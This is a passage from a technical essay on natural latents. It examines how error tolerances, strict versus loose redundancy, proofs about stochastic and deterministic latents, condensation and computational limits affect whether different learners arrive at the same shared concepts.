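The argon is much harder to reverse. A letter in Physics Today's *More on the demons of thermodynamics* emphasises that Erwin Hahn explained his echoes by the ordinary behaviour of non-interacting spins, with no violation of the second law. With such spins, a slightly imperfect pulse gives a slightly imperfect echo. An echo from argon would require reversing the velocity of every atom, and each collision on the way back would multiply any error by a hundred or more. Physicists have produced echoes in solids whose spins do interact, so interaction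 alone doesn't rule them out, but those experiments exploit special properties of the spins in strong magnetic fields, and no comparable method is known for a gas. The territory-first claim is therefore safe for argon, though it depends on what observers can control as well as what they can measure.

### What the physics leaves open

Physics determines which quantities the gas conserves, how fast errors grow, how large a region an observer must measure to estimate the temperature to a given accuracy, and how long the gas takes to reach equilibrium. These facts are the same for every observer, whatever its internal variables or goals.

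But a system may have more than one suitable waiting time. Suppose a box holds an unknown mixture of helium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. About half of any sample of tritium turns into helium every 12 years. Someone who compares the box at noon and at one o'clock can measure practically the same amount of tritium both times, so that amount is part of the natural latent. Someone who compares the box now and in a thousand years will find only helium the second time. The total number of atoms is then still part of the latent, but the original amount of tritium isn't.

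Both results are objective, but physics doesn't determine which interval an observer should use or, as the two kinds of argon show, which properties the observer's instruments must register. Wentworth's human, superintelligence and alien agree about the argon if they measure the same properties and wait for it to settle. A creature that lived for a microsecond in a freshly heated box would find different temperatures in different places and would never have a use for a single temperature for the whole box.

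## How much approximation error is allowed

Temperatures measured in two regions of argon, each a micrometre wide, agree to within about 0.05 degrees, which is close enough for engineering but not exact. The definition of a natural latent therefore needs a tolerance, ε, and the physics of the gas doesn't determine its value. If different tolerances admit different latents, whoever sets the tolerance influences which concepts count as natural.

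### A bit and its noisy copy

X₁ is the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and X₂ is a copy of X₁ that is wrong with probability p. If p = 0, X₁ is an exact natural latent of 1 bit. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ are possible, so the probability table has a single block and only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly. The constant satisfies mediation only when p = 1/2, because X₁ and X₂ are independent only then. No exact natural latent exists for any other p in that range.

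Information theorists knew about this fragility long before anyone defined natural latents. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people can extract in common if one sees X₁ and the other sees X₂. The answer, called the *Gács–Körner common information*, is the entropy of the block label. Wang and colleagues point out that it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities can change it by a large amount. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives an example in which a fresh coin toss replaces the copy 1 per cent of the time. This reduces the information that the two entries share from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but it reduces their Gács–Körner common information from 1 bit to zero.

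Two people with long runs of noisy entries can't extract common bits at a steady rate, even if they are allowed to disagree occasionally. According to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), Gács and Körner showed that the extraction rate is the same for any fixed probability of disagreement below 1.

In 1975 Aaron Wyner defined a measure of the least information a perfect mediator can carry about the pair, which is the smallest possible I(X₁,X₂;Λ). Wyner's measure is at least as large as the mutual information, which is at least as large as the Gács–Körner measure. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

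Suppose p is 0.11, so that the clerk makes a mistake about one time in nine. The two entries share 0.50 bits. Their Gács–Körner common information is zero, and their Wyner common information is 0.86 bits. At least three variables are perfect mediators:

- the original entry;
- the copy;
- a hidden fair coin from which both entries are noisy copies, each wrong with probability 0.058.

The hidden coin gives the right predictions because the entries differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.058 × 0.942, or about 0.11. Wyner proved that no perfect mediator carries less information about the pair than this coin does.

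None of these mediators determines another. The original leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the copy and 0.32 bits about the hidden coin. Three learners could each use a different mediator and make identical predictions, yet none could translate its mediator exactly into another's. There is also no smallest mediator, because it would have to be a function of the original alone and also of the copy alone, and only a constant, which doesn't mediate, meets that condition.

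### What each tolerance lets in

The next table gives the errors, in bits, of these latents and two others, for a careless clerk and a careful one. The redundancy errors are the strict ones, H(Λ|Xᵢ), for whichever entry Xᵢ gives the larger error.

| Latent | Mediation error, p = 0.11 | Redundancy error, p = 0.11 | Mediation error, p = 0.01 | Redundancy error, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
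| The original | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The copy | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The hidden coin | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Whether both entries are 1 | 0.009 | 0.25 | 0.00007 | 0.04 |

In the careless clerk example, every candidate in the table counts as a natural latent over the same observables if the tolerance is half a bit. These include the original, which carries one bit of information, and the constant, which carries none.

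This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the uncertainty about a redund, given a mediator, to the sum of their errors. With the constant as the mediator and the original as the redund, the mediation error is 0.50 bits and the redundancy errors are 0 and 0.50 bits, so the bound is 1 bit. The constant leaves exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the original, so no general theorem about these three errors could give a tighter bound.

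A stricter tolerance excludes the constant, but the latent is still not unique. At 0.3 bits, "whether both entries are 1" qualifies, and by symmetry so does "whether both entries are 0". Knowing either one leaves about 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the other.

With the careful clerk and a tolerance of 0.1 bits, every latent in the table except the constant is natural. The theorem guarantees that any two natural latents at this tolerance leave at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty about each other, and the original and the copy actually leave 0.08 bits. At a tolerance of 0.2 or 0.8 bits, the original is still natural and the constant is still not.

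The theorem gives one reason to reject very large tolerances. If every error may be as large as ε, the theorem guarantees that at most 3ε bits of uncertainty remain. For a latent with 1 bit of entropy, this bound is uninformative once ε reaches a third of a bit. An informative guarantee therefore requires a smaller tolerance, but that still leaves a wide range.

### The bias of a coin

Longer records might be expected to make the errors negligible. Whether they do depends on what the latent is.

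Wentworth and Lorell use a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the majority side in one batch has a redundancy error of only 0.058 bits, but its mediation error is about 2.9 bits because the batches share much more than the one bit it can carry. The majority side is therefore a redund but not a mediator. The bias is a perfect mediator, so it is the more promising natural latent.

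The exact bias fails strict redundancy because no finite number of flips reveals all its digits. The loose definition instead requires each batch to provide as much information about the latent as both batches together. The error is the information that the other batch would add, I(Λ;X₂|X₁). For long batches of n flips, we can calculate in four steps both this error and the information that the batches share.

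1. One batch gives about ½ log₂ n − 0.60 bits of information about the bias.
2. Two batches amount to one batch of 2n flips, which gives ½ log₂ n − 0.10 bits.
3. The other batch therefore adds 0.50 bits, whatever n is.
4. Because the bias is a perfect mediator, the shared information is twice the amount in step 1 minus the amount in step 2, or about ½ log₂ n − 1.10 bits.

| Flips in each batch | Information the batches share | Loose redundancy error of the bias |
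|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 100 | 2.2 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.9 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 8.9 bits | 0.5 bits |

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* reaches the same half-bit limit for a die and explains it in terms of variance. A second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information, however precise the estimate already was. The same reasoning applies to most smooth statistical models with one unknown number.

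With a tolerance of 0.4 bits, the bias of a coin is not a natural latent even over batches of a million flips. This is awkward because the bias of a die or coin is the standard example of an approximate natural latent. The bias does qualify if the tolerance is 0.6 bits, or if the latent is allowed to leave some of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

### How far the errors can fall together

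The last option raises the question of how small both errors can be at once. For some pairs there is an exact answer. Suppose two noisy thermometers hang in the same bath, and their readings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. *Lower bound on Wyner's Common Information* (2021) gives a formula for the least information a latent must carry if its mediation error may be as large as some chosen amount. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* combines this with an identity that holds for any two observables and any latent:

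I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two loose redundancy errors. The right side is the information the latent carries, minus the information the observables share, plus the mediation error. A latent can therefore fail redundancy by carrying more information than the observables share, or by carrying the wrong information and leaving some of the dependence between them unexplained.

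For a perfect mediator, the formula and the identity imply that at least one redundancy error is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) or more. This minimum approaches half a bit as the thermometers become more accurate. If the latent leaves a correlation of r between the readings, the minimum falls to ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)), but the mediation error rises to −½ log₂(1 − r²). These two quantities are equal when r = ρ/(1 + ρ), and no latent can bring all its errors below their shared value at that r.

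| Correlation between the readings | Shared information | Lowest tolerance that admits any latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.32 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 0.21 bits |

Better thermometers raise the lowest possible error slightly, towards about 0.21 bits. It would drop to zero only if the readings were identical. These figures are for loose redundancy, but they are also lower bounds for the strict version, whose errors are never smaller.

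*Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) describes the corresponding formula for a noisy bit, such as the clerk's noisy copy, as unknown. It does state that, for any observables, a latent that carries no information is good enough exactly when the permitted mediation error is at least as large as their mutual information. A constant is therefore a natural latent at any tolerance that large.

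*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* correctly concludes that every shared concept in a noisy world has a minimum error, but that minimum may be negligible. When a die is drawn from the box that holds one die that usually lands on six and one that rarely does, two batches of 20 rolls leave about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty about which die it is. That uncertainty keeps shrinking as the batches grow, because there are only two possibilities and more rolls eventually show which is right. If the hidden fact were a continuous quantity instead, there would always be another digit to estimate.

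### Where to round

Rounding removes the digits that can't be determined from the data. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the bias of a die "to reasonable precision", which avoids infinite entropy, but it doesn't specify how much precision is reasonable. The next table gives approximate errors for two batches of 1,000 coin flips when we round the bias by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells and recording only which cell contains it.

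| Number of cells | Mediation error | Strict redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 10 | 1.0 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 16 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.015 bits | 2.3 bits |

Coarse cells leave much of the dependence between the batches unexplained, while fine cells require more precision than a batch can provide. The best compromise has about 16 cells, with both errors near half a bit. Longer batches allow finer cells, but the errors at the best compromise stay at about half a bit because the uncertainty in the data and the width of the cells shrink together.

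The position of the cells is arbitrary too. Suppose Alice puts boundaries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, while Bob puts his at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. Each of Alice's cells overlaps two of Bob's equally, so her rounded bias leaves exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about his. With more flips per batch, each agent's redundancy error falls towards zero, but the mediation error grows because ten cells capture a shrinking share of what the batches have in common. The theorem's bound therefore never guarantees that the two rounded latents agree.

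Temperature scales have the same difficulty. An exact Celsius reading determines the exact Fahrenheit reading, but a person who knows the temperature only to the nearest whole degree Celsius can't always work out the nearest whole degree Fahrenheit, since one Celsius degree covers 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees.

Alice and Bob disagree about which side of a boundary the bias falls on, but this is less serious than it may seem because both place it within the same small interval. Their rounded values roughly approximate the same quantity, and either agent could translate well by reporting a range. The arbitrariness comes from the strict definition, which requires a discrete variable. The loose definition avoids it but introduces a half-bit error.

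### Absolute and relative error

A half-bit error counts the same under a fixed tolerance whether two batches share 3.9 bits or 8.9, though it seems more serious when they share 3.9.

A fixed tolerance is also harder to meet in large systems. Suppose a ledger has 100 unrelated entries, and the careful clerk copies each with a 1 per cent chance of error. For a single entry, the original has a redundancy error of 0.08 bits, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 bits. For the whole ledger, the error is 8.1 bits, so the original fails even though the copying is just as accurate. The constant fails by more, with a mediation error of 92 bits.

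An alternative is to measure each error as a fraction of the information the observables share. The original then has a relative error of 9 per cent, both for a single entry and for the ledger. The theorem still applies with relative errors. If no error exceeds 5 per cent of the shared information, the uncertainty about the redund that remains given any mediator is at most 15 per cent of the shared information.

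Relative error also helps with the counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, where Alice is almost sure that a communication line copies a million-bit message and Bob is almost sure that it produces noise. Bob's constant latent has a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit, which is within any sensible absolute tolerance. But under his probabilities the message and the output share only that much information, so the constant's relative error is 100 per cent. The latent that records whether the line works, and the message if it does, has a relative error of about 1 in 20,000 for Bob and even less for Alice. A relative tolerance of 1 per cent would therefore exclude Bob's constant and allow this latent, which both agents can use.

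The difficulty arises when the observables are almost independent. If the clerk is wrong 49 per cent of the time, the original and the copy share about 0.0003 bits. Under an absolute tolerance, a constant is an excellent natural latent, and most people would agree that nothing needs explaining. Under a relative tolerance, the constant has an error of 100 per cent, and the errors for the original and the hidden coin are far larger. A learner that insisted on small relative errors would be trying to explain a correlation it could hardly detect.

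Neither measure accounts for how the information will be used. A million-bit message that loses one bit has lost only a millionth of its content, but that bit may show whether a bank account is overdrawn. A banker and a historian could reasonably set different tolerances for the same message. The mediation and redundancy conditions don't include a learner's goals, but goals can still enter through the amount and kind of error the learner accepts.

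### When the exact threshold doesn't matter

A defender of natural latents can reply that the choice of tolerance rarely makes a difference. With two batches of 20 rolls from the box of loaded dice, "which die it is" has an error of about 0.00001 bits, and a constant has an error of almost 1 bit. Two learners with tolerances of 0.001 and 0.5 bits would both accept the die and reject the constant. On this view, learners don't need to agree on a tolerance if there is a wide gap between the candidates' errors and each learner's tolerance falls within it.

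The reply is convincing for hidden facts that have a few distinct values and leave evidence in many places. An animal's species is probably one of these, since dogs differ from cats in thousands of ways and few animals fall in between. According to the discussion of *Natural latents the concepts*, defining a cluster and its members in terms of each other leaves a discrete and typically small set of candidates. This suggests that gaps like the one between dogs and cats could be common among the concepts people have words for.

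Independence from the learner is much weaker for continuous quantities. With two batches of 1,000 coin flips and a tolerance of 1 bit, a learner can divide the range of possible biases into anywhere from 10 to about 30 equal intervals, and the bias rounded to those intervals still qualifies as a natural latent. Lowering the tolerance slightly narrows this range slightly, and no gap separates acceptable roundings from unacceptable ones. The tolerance therefore determines how fine the learner's concept may be, though the concept is always about the same quantity.

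The formulas in *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* show that the lowest possible error for a single pair of thermometers falls steadily as the correlation between their readings rises. The error is 58 per cent of the shared information at a correlation of 0.3, 34 per cent at 0.6, 15 per cent at 0.9 and 7 per cent at 0.99. The only jump comes when the readings become identical. So for a single pair, the formulas don't show the sharp threshold the paper suggests between pairs that overlap enough to have a worthwhile shared concept and pairs that don't.

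Sharp changes do appear when the observables share several quantities. *Introduction*, the first post in the same series, describes the best latent for a given mediation error when all the variables are jointly normal. The permitted error sets what the post calls a "waterline", a level of correlation that may remain unexplained. The latent covers every quantity whose correlation is above the waterline and omits the rest entirely. As the permitted error grows, quantities drop out one at a time.

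For example, suppose two weather stations record temperature and wind speed, which are unrelated. The stations' temperatures have a correlation of 0.99, and their wind speeds have a correlation of 0.1. If the permitted mediation error is below about 0.015 bits, the best latent covers both temperature and wind speed. If it is between about 0.015 and 2.8 bits, the best latent covers only temperature. Learners whose tolerances differ a hundredfold within this range would therefore both leave out wind speed, even if they record temperature, which is continuous, with different precision.

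That agreement depends on the wide gap between 0.99 and 0.1. If the stations recorded a hundred unrelated quantities with correlations spread evenly from 0 to 1, small changes in tolerance would keep adding quantities to the latent or removing them. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* expected such sudden switches, as in a phase change, but wanted them to be rare. They are rare when the correlations fall into well-separated groups. Whether they do depends on the weather and the instruments, so learners can discover it but can't change it by choosing a tolerance.

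## Strict and loose redundancy, and cases with no natural latent

The exact bias of a coin has a loose redundancy error of half a bit, but it fails strict redundancy completely. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets the strict condition a *deterministic* natural latent and one that meets the loose condition a *stochastic* natural latent. If the two definitions lead to different concepts, a learner can also influence what counts as natural by choosing between them.

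### Private noise

Both definitions require I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε. They differ in their redundancy conditions:

- deterministic: H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε
- stochastic: I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

A simple identity connects the two kinds of error:

H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂)

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains once all the data is known. It measures private noise, which only the strict condition counts as error. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, but some stochastic natural latents are not deterministic.

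In the example of the box with the low and high dice, suppose Alice's latent combines the choice of die with an unrelated coin toss, and Bob's combines it with the rainfall in Honolulu. The rolls carry no information about the coin or the rain, so both are exact stochastic natural latents, but neither determines the other.

Here Alice and Bob can drop the noise. An exact stochastic natural latent exists only if the probability table has the block structure described earlier, and in that case the block label is an exact deterministic natural latent. In approximate cases the noise may be harder to separate from the rest of the latent. For example, the digits of a coin's bias become gradually less certain.

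The difference between strict and loose redundancy affects how well one agent's latents can be translated into another's. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell asked when an agent can be sure of expressing its latents in terms of another agent's. Wentworth explained in the discussion of *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) that this version guaranteed only a stochastic function, so Bob could use his latent to find the probability of each value of Alice's latent, but not necessarily the value itself. Strict redundancy avoids this complication, but Wentworth thought it would exclude many realistic models unless a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does.

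### The proof of August 2025

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a similar error. Four months later they announced their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

A reader illustrated the theorem with a bathroom where a mirror fogs at nearly the same temperatures that give someone goose pimples. The mirror's state is X₁, the skin's state is X₂, and the temperature is a stochastic natural latent.

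1. Discard the actual temperature and draw a new one at random from those that fit the state of the mirror. The skin then adds no information about the new temperature once the mirror is known, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell believed that this *resampling* increased the other errors by at most a constant factor.
2. Move to a *Pareto-optimal* latent that is at least as good, meaning one for which no error can fall unless another rises. Any two values of this latent that are possible with the same state of the mirror must then have identical implications for the mirror.
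3. Merge the values that have identical implications. What remains is a function of the mirror's state: whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs.

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the first step was invalid. Its proof used an approximation that works only if resampling leaves the probability of each outcome nearly unchanged. They found a case in which resampling multiplied the error by more than ten, and soon found others in which the factor had no limit.

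For example, suppose that in a trillion nights there is on average one burglary, which always sets off the burglar alarm, and one false alarm. X₁ is whether the alarm rings, X₂ is an accurate police record, and the latent is whether there was a burglary. The police record determines the latent, while the alarm leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on the nights when it rings, which averages 2 trillionths of a bit per night.

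Resampling from the alarm sets the latent by a coin toss whenever the alarm rings, so the new latent indicates a burglary in half the false alarms. Given only the police record, such a false burglary is almost impossible, but the alarm raises its probability to one half. On average, the alarm adds about 20 trillionths of a bit to the record's information about the new latent, ten times the original error. The factor is larger for rarer events. The original latent was already deterministic, so the example refutes the step but not the conclusion.

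In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) recovered a version of the step by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so rare events can't make it arbitrarily large. The result didn't settle the original conjecture, which measures errors in mutual information and entropy.

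The faulty proof doesn't affect the translation theorem, whose own proof uses only standard entropy identities and inequalities and doesn't involve resampling. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had also proved the uniqueness of deterministic natural latents a year earlier. The mistake only reopened the question of how many stochastic latents have a deterministic counterpart.

### Partial results

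Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) then tried to prove the conjecture themselves in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They begin with three latents available for any pair of observables. A constant has a total strict error of I(X₁;X₂), a copy of X₁ has an error of H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ has an error of H(X₂|X₁). The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent does much better than the best of these three.

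A reader pointed out that that approach can't work for every pair. For example, two strings of 200 random bits could have the same first 100 bits as each other, with all their other bits independent. Each of the three simple latents would then have an error of 100 bits, but the shared half would be an exact natural latent.

For two binary variables with even odds, though, the approach nearly succeeds. The gap between the definitions is widest when one variable is a copy of the other that is wrong 11 per cent of the time, as with the careless clerk. The best stochastic latent that Harwood and Gillen found matches the recorded value 95 per cent of the time if the two entries agree, and is a coin toss if they disagree. Its three errors total about 0.275 bits. The errors of the best deterministic latent total 0.50 bits, 1.82 times as much.

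Harwood and Gillen showed that no small change improves their stochastic latent, but they didn't rule out a better one that is very different. Long computer searches over variables with three values found no larger ratio. This was good evidence for the conjecture in small systems, but larger systems were much harder to search because the optimiser kept getting stuck on latents that were only locally best.

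### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a new proof. It establishes that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total strict error of Γ, and the right side is C times the total loose error of Λ. C is the same for every pair of observables, however many values they have.

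Lorell proved this with C = 1,771, compared with 9 in the faulty proof. Contributors have since reduced C to 698 and then to 96. One of them also reported that C must be at least 1.948, slightly above Harwood and Gillen's ratio. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2.

He spent about a month getting language models to construct the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. He released it only as code because he considered it too ugly to write out in prose. A reader posted an analysis of the version with C = 698, written by the language model Claude Opus 5. According to the analysis, one of the proof's main tools is *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation that any function of X₁ can have with any function of X₂. The proof doesn't follow the resampling argument, and Lorell would still like a proof that shows how to construct Γ.

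The code in a proof of this kind could still prove something other than the intended theorem. That is unlikely here, because another researcher had independently written the same conjecture in Lean, without AI and before the proof appeared, and Lorell's code proved that version too after small adjustments.

The theorem also limits how far Γ can differ from the stochastic latents. Suppose Alice's latent has a total loose error of t bits. Its mediation error is then at most t, and the redundancy errors of Γ add up to at most 96t. Because a mediator determines a redund, Alice's latent leaves at most 97t bits of uncertainty about Γ. The same is true of Bob's latent if its total loose error is also t. Both latents therefore nearly determine the same Γ when t is small enough, however much private noise they contain.

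If two observables share 1 bit, a constant latent already has a total strict error of 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a smaller strict error only when the total loose error is below about 0.01 bits. In known cases, the strict and loose errors are much closer than the theorem guarantees. For example, over two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the exact bias has a total loose error of about 1 bit, and rounding it to 16 cells gives a total strict error of about 1.5 bits.

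### Stronger versions that fail

The theorem limits the sum of the errors. One commenter wanted a stronger version in which Γ has no more mediation error than Λ, and only the redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5's analysis gives a counterexample that is easy to check by hand.

Suppose that, in the careless clerk example, Λ shows the original entry at random one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is about 0.495 bits, or 99 per cent of a constant's, and its loose redundancy errors add up to 0.005 bits. A constant's mediation error is 0.50 bits, slightly over the limit. Every non-constant function of the two entries has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.50 bits, a hundred times Λ's total. If Λ shows the entry one time in a million, the ratio rises to a million.

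Λ succeeds because it is usually a constant and occasionally a copy, so its errors are a weighted average of the errors of those two latents. A stochastic latent can reach any point between the two by changing the odds. A deterministic latent is a partition, meaning a fixed division of the possible pairs of values into groups. A small system has only a few partitions, so a deterministic latent's errors can take only a few values.

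The counterexample depends on an exact limit and fails if Γ may have up to twice the mediation error of Λ, because a constant then qualifies again. The commenter agreed that the strong version was false and began looking for a weaker one. One version suggested in the analysis gives mediation a different weight in both sums. The example doesn't refute this version, but nobody has yet proved it.

Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. It covers latents that any single observable determines, latents that take all but one of the observables to determine, and the cases in between.

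### Is there a largest approximate redund?

With a tolerance of 0.09 bits, the careless clerk's entries appear to have no natural latent of either kind, because three errors that add up to 0.275 bits can't all be within the tolerance. A learner whose latent is a mediator can still recover any redund from it.

If one redund contained all the others, it would describe the whole of this guaranteed common ground. When the conditions hold exactly, the block label does this. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered $500 for a proof that an approximate version always exists, and another $500 because a good enough answer would also have settled the first bounty. The largest redund, Ω, would have to meet three conditions:

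- each observable alone is almost as informative about Ω as both together;
- for every redund Γ within the tolerance, I(X₁,X₂;Γ|Ω) is small, so Ω contains almost everything the data reveal about Γ;
- H(Ω|X₁,X₂) is small, so Ω contains little private noise.

All three errors should be small multiples of the tolerance.

The obvious candidate for a largest redund is a bundle of all the redunds, but the errors in a bundle can add up, as they do in the careful clerk's ledger. One commenter used noisy copies like those in the ledger to argue that no largest redund exists in general, because the error exceeds any fixed multiple of the tolerance once the ledger is long enough. But the commenter didn't prove that every way of trimming the bundle loses too much shared information.

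Grisha Pochuev offers a simpler counterexample in the same discussion. X₁ is a string of n random bits, and X₂ is a copy of X₁, except that with probability ε all of X₂ is erased. Each bit is a redund with an error of ε. A latent that always contains the full string has an error of nε, because after an erasure X₂ contains none of it. Pochuev concludes that no fixed multiple of ε is enough to bound the error for strings of every length.

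However, X₂ itself is another candidate for Ω. It contains practically everything that the data reveal about any redund, and its only substantial error is the uncertainty, given X₁, about whether an erasure occurred. If ε is one in a million, that error is about 21 millionths of a bit, however long the string is. As erasures become rarer, the ratio of this error to ε grows without limit, so Pochuev's example still refutes the proportional bound that Wentworth and Lorell asked for. But the error itself falls to zero, so a weaker bound remains possible.

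The ledger is a harder case for a weaker bound. The commenter suggested a bound with a relative tolerance, which lets a redund contain more unshared information if it also contains more shared information.

Neither argument affects the proof of August 2026, which establishes the weaker conjecture without using a largest redund.

### Many latents in place of one

Eisenstat's theory of condensation takes another approach to data without a natural latent. Suppose three newspapers report a football match. All three print the result, s. The first two come from the same town and also print whether it rained there, w. Each paper also prints the outcome of its own coin toss. s, w and the three coin tosses are independent bits.

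No single latent is natural over the three papers. If the latent is the result alone, the first two papers still share a bit about the rain. If it also includes the rain, it can't be read from the third paper. Condensation allows a separate latent for each group of observables, so the result can belong to all three papers, the rain to the first two, and each coin toss to one.

*Condensation*, Abram Demski's introduction to the theory of that name, contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, which deals with encoding everything at once. A good condensation has to encode every subset of the observables efficiently. A subset's score is the sum of the information in all the latents that contribute to any of its members. The score can't be less than the subset's entropy, because those latents must determine its members exactly. A condensation is perfect if the score equals the entropy for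 every subset.

The third newspaper has 2 bits of entropy, and so do its two latents combined, the result and the paper's own coin toss. A single latent containing all five independent bits would do equally well for the three papers together, but it would need 5 bits to describe the third paper alone.

Perfect condensations are also demanding. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, every latent in one must be a function of each observable it contributes to. Approximate condensations work best when a few observations are enough to determine each latent. For example, a few points are often enough to locate the centre of a cluster.

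The summary also proves conversions in both directions between natural latents and condensations. Any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. The natural latent becomes the latent for the whole set, and each observable keeps a latent of its own. In the other direction, the latents that contribute to more than one observable together form a weak natural latent, which can be recovered even if any one observable is left out. In the newspaper example, this latent is the result and the rain together, and any two papers reveal both. The usual, stronger redundancy condition holds approximately if nearly all the shared information is in the latent for the whole set rather than in latents for smaller groups.

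In the newspaper example, two learners can also have different latents for the same group. Alice might use w as the latent for the first two newspapers, while Bob uses w XOR s, which encodes whether the rain matched the result. Both condensations are perfect. Bob's latent alone gives no information about the rain, but together with the result it determines whether it rained.

Approximate agreement can be looser still. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. Alice records the walker's position at the halfway point, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Bob divides the time at slightly different points. Given the position at any of these points, the steps before and after it are independent, so both schemes explain the walk. None of Alice's latents exactly matches one of Bob's, but a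 few of hers together determine each of his with reasonable confidence.

Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match when both learners' latents are *well separated*, meaning that different latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables. Many ordinary cases don't meet this condition. For example, one latent might describe a whole tree in a picture and another might describe one of its branches. If the branch makes up much of the tree, the two latents contribute to similar sets of points, so they may not be well separated.

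Learners still need the same observables and predictive distribution, and they have to decide how much error to allow in each condition. They also have to decide when a set of observables is large enough to reveal a latent. They could count the observables, but a hundred neighbouring points in a picture reveal less about the shape of a tree than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat therefore allows other rules, such as requiring an observation within a certain distance of every part of the tree. He would prefer the choice of rule to be approximately unique as well, but his theory doesn't yet determine it.

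## The computation needed to find a latent

When the redundancy error H(Λ|X₁) is zero, some function gives the latent from the observable, but computing that function may take arbitrarily long. Entropy and mutual information measure what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted coded messages, which share a great deal of information, in Shannon's sense, with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't break the code. The learner's computing power might therefore also influence which latents count as natural.

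### A seed that nobody can recover

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into two 256-bit strings, X₁ and X₂.

The seed determines both strings, so the strings are independent given the seed and the mediation error is zero. The redundancy error is small because there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds but 2²⁵⁶ possible values of each string. If the generator maps seeds to strings roughly at random, the probability that a second seed gives the same X₁ is about 2⁻¹²⁸. X₁ therefore leaves only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ bits of uncertainty about the seed, and so does X₂. The seed is a natural latent at any sensible tolerance, and the two strings share 128 bits.

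The obvious way to find the seed is to run the generator on one candidate after another until the output matches. This takes 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. A machine that made a billion billion attempts per second would need about five trillion years.

With a good generator, no efficient method does noticeably better. Let D be a test that reads a string and answers 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is

|P(D = 1 on the generator's output) − P(D = 1 on truly random bits)|

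*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a pseudorandom generator. It covers every test that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. Any such test's advantage in telling the generator's output from random bits must shrink faster than 1 divided by any power of the seed's length. The test may use the generator's program, since only the seed is secret. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they do if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

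Suppose Bob can run only efficient algorithms. To him, X₁ and X₂ look like 512 unrelated coin tosses, because any efficient test that detected a relationship between the two strings would also distinguish the generator's output from random bits. A constant therefore seems to him to satisfy both conditions perfectly. For Alice, who has unlimited computing power, a constant has a mediation error of 128 bits.

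### What happens to the translation theorem

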